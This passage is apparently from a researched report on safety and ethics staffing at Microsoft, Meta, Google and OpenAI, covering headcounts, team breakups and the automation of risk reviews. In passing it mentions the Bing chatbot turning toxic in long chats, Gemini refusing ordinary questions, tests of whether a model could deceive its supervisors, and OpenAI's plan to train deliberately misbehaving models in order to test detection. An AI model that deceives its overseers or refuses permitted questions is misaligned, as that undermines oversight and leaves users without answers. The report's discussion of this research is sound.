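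The totals are much less useful for working out what happened while the team was shrinking. Microsoft published its first number in May 2023, after the reorganisation and the dismissals, and compared it only with 2017, when it was starting its responsible AI work. Almost any 2023 figure would look like growth from that baseline. The number of responsible-AI staff may have risen throughout the winter of 2022 to 2023, or it may have dipped when the company cut 10,000 jobs, then recovered. The growth Microsoft reported in 2024 is measured from the level after the cuts.

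The totals also do not show what happened to the people who moved. Crampton described them as specialists whom Microsoft had placed in research and design teams, so the company could reasonably have kept counting them among its 350. In that case the October 2022 reorganisation would not have lowered the headcount, even though the team could no longer carry out its plans.

The launch of the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot, illustrates how little can be predicted from a headcount. According to Microsoft, staff began testing GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind it, in the late summer of 2022. Several rounds of red teaming followed before the limited release in February 2023. Users then found that in very long conversations the chatbot could answer in a tone Microsoft had not intended, and the company limited the length of chats until it could fix the problem. Meyer wrote that the safeguards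 had failed to stop the chatbot from behaving "like a toxic creep". Microsoft presumably had some hundreds of people working on responsible AI at the time, and seven in the ethics and society team. A full ethics and society team might have predicted the problem with long conversations, but there is no evidence that it would have, and the remaining staff were able to respond once the problem appeared.

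### After 2024: fewer numbers about staff

Microsoft's 2024 report listed the 16.6% rise among its key takeaways. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives no staff total in its takeaways, which cover tools, regulation, reviews and research, or in its account of how the company governs AI. That account does report that the AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, staff produced 738 hackathon projects with some focus on responsible AI, and 99% of employees completed an ethics course with a section on the subject. Microsoft had also reported 99% for the previous year, so the course completion rate has little room to improve.

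The structure had also become more complex. Each division now had a corporate vice president who answered for its compliance with responsible AI policy and sat on the company's Responsible AI Council. A division lead and lead champions worked under the vice president. This gives each division a named senior person to hold responsible, which a central team of 30 could not have done. But these executives oversee their own groups and presumably want their groups' products to ship. The AI Red Team, which tests the highest-risk systems, is independent of the product teams.

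A new total would have been hard to compare with the old one anyway. In the 2025 report, the responsible AI community includes Microsoft Research, the Red Team, the Aether advisory committee, the engineers who build responsible AI tools, and the network of champions and division leads. If a future count included all of Microsoft Research, it could far exceed 400 without any new appointments.

The online summary of Microsoft's 2026 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* does not give the size of the company's responsible-AI staff. It reports that Microsoft trained nearly 20,000 engineers, policymakers and customers, reviewed more than 100 enacted or proposed laws, and consulted over 250 clinicians about Copilot Health, a version of its AI assistant for medical questions. Its only figure for employees is the 80 or so, from more than 30 teams, who helped rewrite the Responsible AI Standard, and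 many of them may not otherwise work on responsible AI.

Microsoft has published the annual report it promised in 2023, but it did not promise to keep publishing a headcount. A staff total would be more useful now than it was then, because the workload seems to have grown a great deal. Citing the 2026 edition, the Venezuelan outlet Nueva Prensa reports in *Microsoft refuerza su modelo de gobernanza* that the company completed more than 450 sensitive-use reviews in a year, along with about 2,500 pre-release assessments of generative AI products and features. If this is right, sensitive-use reviews were nearly three times as frequent as in 2022 to 2023. An internal tool introduced in 2024, which gathers the required documentation in one place, may have made some of the increase easier to handle. Apart from that, the company needed many more reviewers or less time for each review.

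## Meta: Responsible Innovation, Responsible AI and the safety workforce it cites

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, says that around 40,000 people work on safety and security, about a hundred times the responsible-AI total that Microsoft published. The two ethics teams that Meta broke up in 2022 and 2023 had some 60 members between them at their largest, less than 0.2% of the 40,000, and neither seems to have had much power over products. A third group, the reviewers who had to approve changes to Meta's apps before launch, did have that power, but in 2025 Meta began handing most of their decisions to software.

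### Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook (now Meta), set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) quotes a blog post in which Stewart wrote that the team helped others to "proactively surface and address potential harms to society in all that we build". Its roughly two dozen members, including engineers and ethics specialists, consulted outside privacy specialists, academics and users about new products and updates. The team advised Facebook Dating not to include a race filter, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the news of the closure and is cited by PC Gamer.

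The team was about the size of Microsoft's ethics and society team and did similar work, advising colleagues while they were still deciding what to build. Stewart described it as helping other teams see problems, which is far less than the power to stop a launch.

In July 2022 Meta reported its first fall in revenue since it became a public company, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that teams were "going to shrink". By early September Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team. The company told the *Journal* that it remained committed to the team's aims and that most members would continue similar work elsewhere at Meta, but it did not guarantee everyone a new job.

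Six months later, Meta told Bove (2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*) that most of the members were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. This is useful because companies rarely report where people went, though "most" of two dozen could mean anywhere from 13 to 23 people. It also differs a little from the plan Meta gave in September, when it said "more issue-specific teams" would take over, according to Android Central's *Meta is disbanding the team responsible for making its products more ethical*. A team handling one kind of harm across all of Meta's apps would be a small central team, not embedded staff. The two descriptions may still overlap, since a product group can have its own specialists on one issue.

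### Responsible AI

Responsible AI was a separate team that dealt with the machine-learning systems inside Meta's products. Accounts differ on when it began. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* says Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an architect of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of the division in 2018, with the task of curbing the algorithm's tendency to promote disinformation and hate speech. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* dates the team to 2019. Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* says it started with 30 people in 2020 and grew to nearly 40. That article summarizes a *Business Insider* report and was written partly with AI tools, so its details deserve some caution.

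The team looked for problems in how Meta trained its AI, for example by checking whether models had learned from a wide enough range of material. IBTimes UK gives an example of the failures Meta's automated systems had caused, in which Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", leading to his arrest. The team's most visible product was a set of more than 20 "system cards", public descriptions of how AI chooses what to recommend on Facebook and Instagram.

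#### Little control over its own work

*Business Insider*'s report, as IBTimes UK relays it, described a team with little autonomy, whose initiatives required lengthy negotiations before they could be carried out. Some insiders complained that the system cards had taken too long. Benzinga mentions "competing interests and competing for resources", so the delay may have resulted from the team's weak position rather than idleness. Candela also took on a problem where profit and safety conflicted. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* cites reports from 2020 that Facebook's leaders had blocked internal attempts to reduce the extreme content its algorithm promoted, for fear of losing profits. Candela left in 2021.

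After Jerome Pesenti, the vice president in charge of AI, left Meta, the company merged Responsible AI with a social impact team and cut its staff. In 2022 it also decentralised the unit so its members worked more closely with product design groups. After further layoffs in 2023, the team had an estimated 25 people by that autumn, over a third fewer than at its peak. IBTimes UK quotes a description of it as "a shell of a team".

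Its purpose had changed too. One insider described the new purpose as how to "make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti, by then an outsider with little reason to flatter the company, told *Business Insider* that he found the turn to compliance reasonable, though he acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it. He attributed the change to Esteban Arcaute, the team's engineering lead. In March 2023 Arcaute, as director of Responsible AI, assured Bove that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta".

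#### The split

Before hosting an international AI safety summit in autumn 2023, Britain asked companies to set out their policies. Meta replied that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team". AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, lists the reply as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* and dates it to 20 October 2023. About four weeks later, the news site The Information reported that Meta was breaking up the team.

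The sentence may have been accurate at the time, since paying 25 people is a form of investment. But the team was much smaller than it had been, and a government official reading the document would have had no way to know that. It is also very likely that someone at Meta was already discussing the reorganisation.

According to Verdict, most members of the Responsible AI team moved to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed in February 2023 to build products, and the rest went to its AI infrastructure division. A Meta spokesman, Jon Carvill, said that the company would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development" and that the members would keep supporting such work across Meta. Another statement, which ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* quotes from Reuters, said the aim was to bring staff "closer to the development of core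 products and technologies", which is the usual argument for embedding safety staff in product teams.

The argument is weaker for the team's existing work. System cards describe the algorithms that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram, while the generative AI group makes chatbots and image tools. If the specialists worked on the products of the group they joined, most of them moved away from the ranking algorithms that Candela had set out to fix.

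Michael Bennett, who leads work on responsible AI at Northeastern University, suggested a different motive in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, so Meta might have expected legal compliance to become more pressing than advice from its own ethicists. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst quoted in the same article, thought it made sense to move ethics staff closer to engineers, but said that companies still need a separate layer for risk, legal and compliance oversight. Meta had such a layer in the reviewers who judged product changes before launch.

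### The 40,000

On 31 January 2024, less than three months after the split, Zuckerberg testified at a US Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Zuckerberg (2024) wrote in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, "We have around 40,000 people overall working on safety and security," and added that Meta had invested over $20 billion since 2016, including around $5 billion in the last year. Meta's blog post from the same day, *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences* (2024), repeats these figures almost word for word.

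The senators followed up with written questions. In its reply of 19 April, Meta (2024) gave a short history of the number and some annual spending figures.

| Year | People working on safety and security | Spending on safety and security |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 10,000 (implied) | |
| 2018 | 20,000 | |
| 2020 | 35,000 | |
| 2021 | | about $5 billion |
| 2022 | over 40,000 | approximately $6 billion |
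| 2023 | | around $5 billion |
| Early 2024 | around 40,000 | |

#### Who is in the count

For 2018, Meta said that its total included content reviewers, systems engineers and security experts. For 2020, it also listed teams with backgrounds in law enforcement, online safety, analytics and forensic investigation, who review suspect content and report findings to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Neither list mentions AI ethics, though Meta did not present either as complete.

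Most of the 40,000 people are probably reviewers. Elsewhere in the same reply, Meta says it employs "tens of thousands of human reviewers", which taken literally means at least 20,000, or half the total. The 40,000 are therefore mainly trust and safety staff.

Senator Richard Durbin, the committee's chairman, had asked for the number of employees. Meta answered with a number of "people" and did not separate its own employees from contractors. A rough check suggests that a large share of the 40,000 are contractors. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta had 75,945 employees in June 2025. If all 40,000 were on its payroll, more than half of a company that also builds apps, sells advertising and designs headsets would work on safety. It is far more likely that outside vendors employ many of the reviewers, as they seem to at X. This estimate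 is too rough to tell whether 15,000 or 30,000 are contractors.

#### How long the figure stayed the same

Durbin asked for figures for each year from 2019 to 2023. Meta gave figures for 2018, 2020 and 2022 and said it still had around 40,000. It gave no figure for 2023, the year of the restructuring. On the layoffs, Meta wrote that companies across the industry had cut staff and that its own restructuring "does not change the commitment" to child safety, but it did not say how many safety staff had left.

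Meta's stated total barely changed, from "over" 40,000 in 2022 to "around" 40,000 in April 2024. In that time Meta closed Responsible Innovation, cut and then split Responsible AI, and restructured the whole company. It may have protected its safety staff from the cuts, or hired more vendor staff as employees left. The total could also have fallen to 38,500 and still be fairly described as "around 40,000", though a loss of 1,500 people would be more than twenty times the size of both ethics teams together.

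Meta's reported safety spending fell by roughly a sixth, from about $6 billion in 2022 to about $5 billion in 2023, though because both figures are rounded, the true fall could be much smaller or nearly twice as large. Zuckerberg's testimony gave only the 2023 figure, followed by the words "in the last year alone", which made a decrease sound like an acceleration. Spending also covers technology, so it could have fallen because software got cheaper. Still, this is the only sign in Meta's own figures that its safety effort may have shrunk in 2023.

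The totals are also hard to reconcile with each other. Spending from 2021 to 2023 adds up to about $16 billion. If the total since 2016 was only a little over $20 billion, Meta would have spent roughly $1 billion a year through 2020, while its safety workforce grew from 10,000 to 35,000. It would then have spent five times as much in 2021, with a workforce perhaps a tenth larger. Either the actual total was well over $20 billion or Meta changed what it counted as safety spending.

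#### A general number at a hearing about children

Zuckerberg cited the 40,000 figure right after saying he was proud of his teams' work on child safety. Only the word "overall" indicated that the number covered every kind of abuse, including scams and hate speech.

Durbin asked how many of these people worked on child sexual exploitation and what Meta spent on it. Meta replied that it did not break down its staff or budget that way, because the same tools combat several kinds of abuse and the work "is embedded throughout the company", and then repeated the 40,000 figure. The explanation is partly reasonable. Software that detects financial scams may also catch sextortion, in which criminals blackmail people with intimate images, and its engineers could not easily divide their hours between the two. But Meta could have estimated full-time equivalents, or at least counted the specialists who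 handle nothing else. It tracks other parts of this work closely. According to its testimony, it removed 16.9 million pieces of child exploitation content from Facebook in a single quarter.

OPB's *‘You have blood on your hands,’ Senator tells Mark Zuckerberg* (2024) reported the 40,000 figure alongside internal emails showing that Zuckerberg declined to hire staff to protect children online. The two are consistent, since a company with a very large safety workforce can still turn down a request for more people in one area, but the refusal was more relevant to a hearing about children.

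### Risk reviews pass from people to software

When Meta changed its apps, its reviewers used to assess whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. For their NPR report *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Until then, people had done almost all of them, and no update could go out to billions of users without the reviewers' approval. An agreement between Meta and the US Federal Trade Commission had required privacy reviews since 2012.

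The new process has three steps:

- The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
- In most cases an AI system returns an "instant decision" that identifies areas of risk and sets requirements for dealing with them.
- The product team verifies that it has met the requirements, and then launches.

People still review some projects, such as those that pose new kinds of risk or where the product team chooses to ask for more feedback, but human review is no longer the default. In a March 2025 post, Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, called the change "empowering product teams". The roll-out continued through April and May.

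Meta said that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that it still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents show, however, that Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and what it calls integrity, which includes violent content and falsehoods. Both accounts could be true if most changes in these areas are trivial, such as a new colour for a button that reports abuse. But somebody has to recognise the changes that aren't trivial, and the AI system relies on a questionnaire completed by the people who want to launch the change.

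Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. The company evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger may not be a neutral judge, because Meta dissolved the unit he had led, but he had watched product teams assess themselves. He accepted that Meta could sensibly automate some of the process but objected to pushing it too far.

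Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, argued for the change. She said that people can do only so much, and that automated systems could reduce duplicated effort, provided that people check them. Meta's audits are presumably meant to be that check. An audit after launch can correct the system's later decisions, but users will already have the feature.

The change probably affected safety at Meta more than the end of either ethics team did. Responsible Innovation advised and Responsible AI negotiated, but the reviewers could hold up a launch. Meta moved that power to the product teams and software without announcing any change in safety headcount. Users in the EU may see less of a difference, because an internal announcement said Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep decision-making and oversight for products in the EU.

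Meta was also relying more on AI to moderate posts. In its quarterly integrity report, published the same week, it wrote that large language models were beginning to outperform people in select policy areas. It was using them to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules, so reviewers could concentrate on the rest. Reviewers make up so much of the 40,000 that the total may eventually depend on how many of them Meta thinks it still needs.

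### Job cuts in the risk organisation

In October 2025, five months after NPR's report, Protti told employees in Meta's risk organisation that the company was eliminating some of their jobs. Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*, a digest of a *Business Insider* story, quotes his memo: "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did." He gave no number. A Meta spokesman, Thomas Richards, confirmed the cuts and the memo. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the reported number at more than 100.

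Protti's reason was that Meta had replaced "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process. He said technology would now handle many routine decisions and free his teams to focus on the most complex ones. In May the company had answered its critics by saying human experts would still judge hard cases. That assurance still holds if Meta dismissed only the people who did routine checks. But the reviewers who spot unusual cases are often those who have seen many ordinary ones, and they are hard to replace.

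Outsiders cannot tell whether the 100 jobs were a tenth or a third of the risk organisation without knowing its size. The jobs were only 0.25 per cent of 40,000, so Meta could have repeated its Senate testimony unchanged the next day. Meta also cut 600 roles in Superintelligence Labs, its AI division, in the same week, according to Shibu.

### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026, Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Superintelligence Labs was hiring three founders of the security startup Virtue AI and other members of its team. Virtue sold companies tools for automated red teaming, AI governance and "runtime guardrails", which check an AI system's behaviour while it is in use. Meta was building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and an internal memo described keeping such systems "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" as foundational.

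Meta hired the team without buying the company, as it had done in March with Dreamer, a startup that helps people build agents. Meta split the team between managers. Two of the founders, Bo Li and Dawn Song, reported to Nat Friedman, an executive at Superintelligence Labs, and another, Sanmi Koyejo, reported to Rob Fergus, who runs Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory.

On 2 October Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue. Gold (2026) writes in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that they had joined four months earlier, though the news reports of their hiring and departure are only 14 weeks apart. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed clashing work styles. "Unfortunately, the arrangement didn't work out as planned," he said, adding that Superintelligence Labs remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk.

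The explanation is thin but plausible, since a startup's team can easily fit badly into a company of Meta's size. Virtue had previously worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, so a lack of expertise is an unlikely reason. It is harder to say how much the episode set Meta back. Fourteen weeks is enough time to start building defences for agents but rarely enough to finish them, and Meta would have needed other staff to take over whatever the group had begun. An outside count of Meta's AI safety staff in August, based on professional profiles and news reports, would have included some of the best-known names in the field, but it would have been out of date by October.

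## Google: ethics teams reorganized while DeepMind reports growth

In January 2024 Google split up the team that checked its projects against the company's rules for AI. Seven months later, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their AGI safety team had grown by 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024. The two teams did different work in different parts of the company, so the growth of one is hardly evidence about the other.

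### The Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI team. In December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had fired her after a dispute over her paper on the dangers of large language models. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for using an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru, according to Tech Brew's *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). A day earlier, the company had put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, according to Grant and Bass's *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (2021). That May, Croak promised to double her team to 200 researchers, which implies that she had about 100. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had also agreed to a larger operating budget, according to Mickle's *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (2021). Croak set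 no date for the hiring, so it is hard to say that Google missed its target. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) found Google "light on details", and former members said they had seen little progress on headcount or funding. They may not have known about the latest hires, but Google offered no figures that contradicted them.

### Reviews against the AI Principles

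Google's Responsible Innovation team had a more formal job than the team of the same name that Meta closed in 2022. It checked projects from across Google against the AI Principles, the company's rules for developing and using AI, which at the time ruled out weapons and violations of human rights. According to the trade site OODA Loop, the team was part of the office of compliance and integrity in Google's global affairs division. It did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the chatbot Bard, according to Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain*. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI handled almost 150 sensitive-use cases in 11 months at about the same time, though a Google review may have been a quicker check.

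In January 2024 the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, who had helped write the AI Principles. *Wired*'s *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) reported that Google was dividing the team of about 30 people. Around 90% moved to trust and safety, and the rest, about three people, stayed where they were. *Wired* found no layoffs. But Sara Tangdall, the team's lead ethics specialist for the AI Principles, also left that month, and BTW Media reports that she took a job at Salesforce.

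Google merged the team into another unit, and two of the team's most senior people left, so Google's safety headcount would have fallen by two. It was less clear who would do the reviews, because three people could not manage 500 a year. The 27 who moved might have kept reviewing projects from their new posts, but some employees had not heard how Google would divide the work, and a company spokesman, Brian Gabriel, declined to explain.

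Gabriel said the change brought responsible innovation "to the center of trust and safety efforts" and would strengthen it and extend it across the company. This argument has some merit, because trust and safety is a much larger organisation with its own procedures for testing products, and a team of 30 could never have examined everything Google builds. *Wired* reported that most Google teams did not have to submit their projects for review, so Responsible Innovation depended partly on colleagues who chose to ask. The same specialists might see more projects in a unit that product teams already have to deal with.

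The main argument against the merger is that the two groups look for different problems. Trust and safety staff mostly ask how outsiders could misuse a Google service. The AI Principles also covered what Google itself should refuse to build, and a weapons project could violate them even if no user misused it. Trust and safety staff can consider such violations too, but the head of the department has many other responsibilities, and Gennai, who had made this her job, had left.

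### Trust and safety cuts during the Gemini launch

Within weeks, the department that had taken in most of the Responsible Innovation team was cutting jobs. On 1 March 2024, Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) reported layoffs in the trust and safety solutions group. Fewer than 10 of the team's roughly 250 people lost their jobs, less than 4%. Google had also asked members of the group to stand by over the weekend to deal with problematic answers from Gemini, its new AI model. Marianas Variety's *Google trims jobs in trust and safety*, which carried the same story, explains that trust and safety teams set up guardrails for AI products and try to anticipate what bad actors will do.

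So few people were affected that the change probably did little lasting damage, and the timing was more embarrassing than the scale. Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures and refused to answer questions such as where Palestine is, according to 404 Media, and Google was asking for "multiple volunteers" to work on a fix over the weekend. Google had too few people on that task at that moment if it needed volunteers, though ten more might not have prevented the problem.

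404 Media reported on further layoffs in May, on the legal investigations team. A union representing Google workers objected that the company had just reported its best quarterly profit ever, on revenue of more than $80 billion. Stephen McMurtry, a senior software engineer and member of the union's board, said the layoffs were "not driven by genuine financial constraints". His point is stronger than the usual complaint about layoffs because a profitable company chooses which work to stop paying for. But it applies to every job Google cut that year and does not show that executives singled out safety.

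Part of the legal investigations team vets police requests for user data. This is trust and safety work according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's published list of functions, although Google's organisation chart puts these employees elsewhere. Anchorage Daily News (2024) quotes an expert who called the reduction "a cause for concern" and saw it as part of a pattern of technology companies cutting their compliance and trust and safety teams. Including this reduction in a count of Google's 2024 safety cuts could change the total more than including the loss of fewer than 10 people in March.

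In April 2024 Pichai wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future* that the company had recently moved several responsibility teams into the central trust and safety team, "where we are investing more in AI testing and evals". He also announced that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research, the division where Croak had set up her centre, would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The March layoffs don't contradict the promised investment, since a company can cut moderators or managers while hiring testers. Pichai gave no figures for the layoffs or the investment.

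### DeepMind's growth rates

DeepMind's AGI safety staff reported the two growth rates themselves, near the top of an August 2024 summary of their recent research, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024). One of the team's two parts worked on AGI alignment, which includes methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors and for understanding what happens inside a model. The other, Frontier Safety, tested Google's models for dangerous capabilities and wrote the Frontier Safety Framework.

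The post does not give the team's size, which makes the rates hard to interpret. When a reader asked, one author replied that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the team's boundaries. The rates were based on one way of drawing them, though the author expected others to give similar results.

Growth of 39% and then 37% multiplies a team by about 1.9, so the base can be worked out from the final size.

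| | If 30 people in August 2024 | If 50 people in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | about 16 | about 26 |
| Start of 2024 | about 22 | about 36 |
| August 2024 | 30 | 50 |
| Added in 20 months | about 14 | about 24 |

This is fast growth for a research team, and it was faster in 2024 than in 2023, since the 2024 rate covers only part of the year. But the team added fewer people in those 20 months than the roughly 27 whom Google moved out of Responsible Innovation at once. The post also doesn't separate new hires from transfers from other parts of Google. The Responsible AI teams that Pichai moved to DeepMind probably did not inflate the rates, because the post describes DeepMind's ethics and responsibility teams as separate groups that the AGI team collaborates with. They would have inflated any count of safety staff across DeepMind, even if Google had hired nobody.

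The AGI safety team was also only part of DeepMind's safety staff. It belonged to a larger organisation under Anca Dragan, one of the post's authors. That organisation also included Gemini Safety, which trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. When the authors replied about the team's size, they left out this group and others who worked on present-day safety. The growth rates therefore covered a narrower group than a typical headcount claim, and the authors were fairly open about this.

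#### After 2024

Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 update covers nearly two years of research but gives no newer figure for the team's size or growth rate. It says the team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, which suggests a productive group but doesn't show how large it is. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised several roles across all the team's areas, so the team was apparently still growing or at least replacing people who left. Farquhar and Shah mention with some pride that many former members now work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, though these departures still count as attrition for Google, even if the field as a whole has lost nothing.

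The team was probably growing more slowly than its competitors. According to a summary published with Robert Wiblin's interview of Rohin Shah, who leads the team, DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI when the interview was recorded in December 2025. The summary gives no figures for the comparison, and outside estimates that compare the developers have their own problems, but Shah had no reason to understate his own team's recruitment.

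Shah's account suggests that more researchers would not solve all of his team's problems. He said the team knew what it wanted to do but found it hard to get the work into Gemini, where a safety change could interfere with any of a hundred other requirements, such as speed or multilingual ability. Google could therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, which is why he wanted more software engineers who would "do the obvious thing and land it".

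He was also sceptical of firm safety commitments by companies, arguing that researchers keep changing their minds about what works. He was talking about technical measures, though, and a promise to employ a certain number of people would be much less likely to go out of date. Still, DeepMind's published rates describe past growth and are not a commitment, unlike Croak's figure of 200 researchers.

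### Adding the teams together

Between January and August 2024, Responsible Innovation lost two people named in press reports, trust and safety solutions lost fewer than 10, and the AGI safety team gained between 8 and 14. Adding up these figures, which come from different accounts, gives a rough net change somewhere between a loss of 3 and a gain of 11, in groups that began the year with a little over 300 people in total. On these figures, Google could have accurately described its safety staffing as stable. The total leaves out the legal investigations team and Gemini Safety, and including either could turn a net gain into a net loss, or the reverse.

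But the new researchers could not take over the reviewers' work. The AGI safety team's evaluations look for dangerous capabilities, and its researchers thought their tests on Gemini 1.5 were good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. A model can pass all of those tests and still put the wrong people in a picture of a historical scene, the kind of failure that had trust and safety staff working weekends. Moderators, in turn, would not be much use in judging whether a model could deceive its supervisors. The July 2026 hiring post makes the same distinction, describing the team as concerned with more severe harms, from more advanced AI, than the rest of DeepMind.

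Some people do both kinds of work, and in 2026 Google moved a team of them.

### Ninety people leave DeepMind

In late August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move its "AI responsibility" team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the reorganisation to early September. Pichai and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had announced wider changes to the laboratory on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

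The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The first task belongs to AGI safety, and the second is closer to responsible AI. The team had about 90 members, probably more than the AGI safety team had two years earlier.

Staff feared that the move would compromise the independence of their research and make it harder to detect threats, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the *Journal*'s report. Without close access to the people developing Gemini, they might not know which questions to study. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

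Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on Quartz, also reports DeepMind executive Helen King's assurance that the team's remit, access, computing power and headcount would stay the same.

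King's assurance is more useful than a headcount because it covers three other things the team needs. Of these, access matters most to the staff's complaint, and members will find out fairly soon whether they still have it. But the assurance doesn't cover the reporting line, the only thing Google said it was changing. A team that studies whether chatbots harm their users will now report to executives who also have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. Those executives may never interfere with a study, but they have a reason to prefer findings that the products are safe.

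Moving the team to global affairs could conceivably make it more independent, because reviewers inside DeepMind answer to people who want to release the next model, and global affairs is a step removed from that pressure. But nothing in the staff's complaints or Google's reply suggests that global affairs has any power over launches, which weakens the argument.

The move also seems to conflict with Pichai's reason for sending the Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024, which was to bring them closer to the models. Some of the same people may have moved in both directions. Google's new explanation, that the teams should be closer to each other, is more plausible if Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* correctly places trust and safety within global affairs. In that case the 90 would join the division where most of the former Responsible Innovation staff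 had gone, and Google would have gathered much of its review work in one place, but further from the engineers who could act on it.

Google refused the transfers, which kept the team at its full size on the day of the move, as King had promised. The people it refused can still resign, and several other AI developers are looking for staff with their experience.

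## OpenAI, 2023 to 2024: Superalignment and AGI Readiness

Many of OpenAI's safety staff left the company in 2024, so it could not have kept them by refusing transfer requests, as Google did to keep its AI responsibility team whole during a 2026 move. OpenAI also closed two teams that year. Superalignment, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people, ended in May. AGI Readiness, which advised executives and the board on how well the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI, ended in October. The heads of both teams resigned, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members or invited them to look for other jobs in the company, so the year's losses came from both attrition and management decisions.

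### What Superalignment was for

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) and gave it four years to solve the problem. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, wrote the announcement. Sutskever was a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Leike was head of alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human intentions.

Sutskever and Leike argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot to behave well, would stop working. In this method, people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, but people cannot reliably tell good answers from bad ones when the system is much smarter than they are. The two thought such a system could arrive within the decade and acknowledged that OpenAI had no way to control it.

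The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To train this automated researcher, the team would use AI systems to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone, and would study how models apply what they learn under supervision to tasks that nobody can check. It would then validate the result with automated searches for bad behaviour and for worrying patterns inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train badly behaved models to test whether its methods caught the worst of them.

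All of this required training and running large models, so the team's progress depended on computer chips as much as on people. This is presumably why OpenAI publicly promised computing power rather than a specific number of researchers.

The announcement made the team sound newer than it was. Leike said that most of the previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and other members came from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI was advertising for researchers and engineers, but its safety headcount had probably barely changed on the day of the announcement.

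### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI stated its promise in two ways. In the opening lines of the announcement, it dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to the effort. Further down, it spread the same 20% "over the next four years" and dedicated it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, with the new team as its main research bet and many other teams contributing. Under the second wording, OpenAI could have counted some of the other teams' work towards the total.

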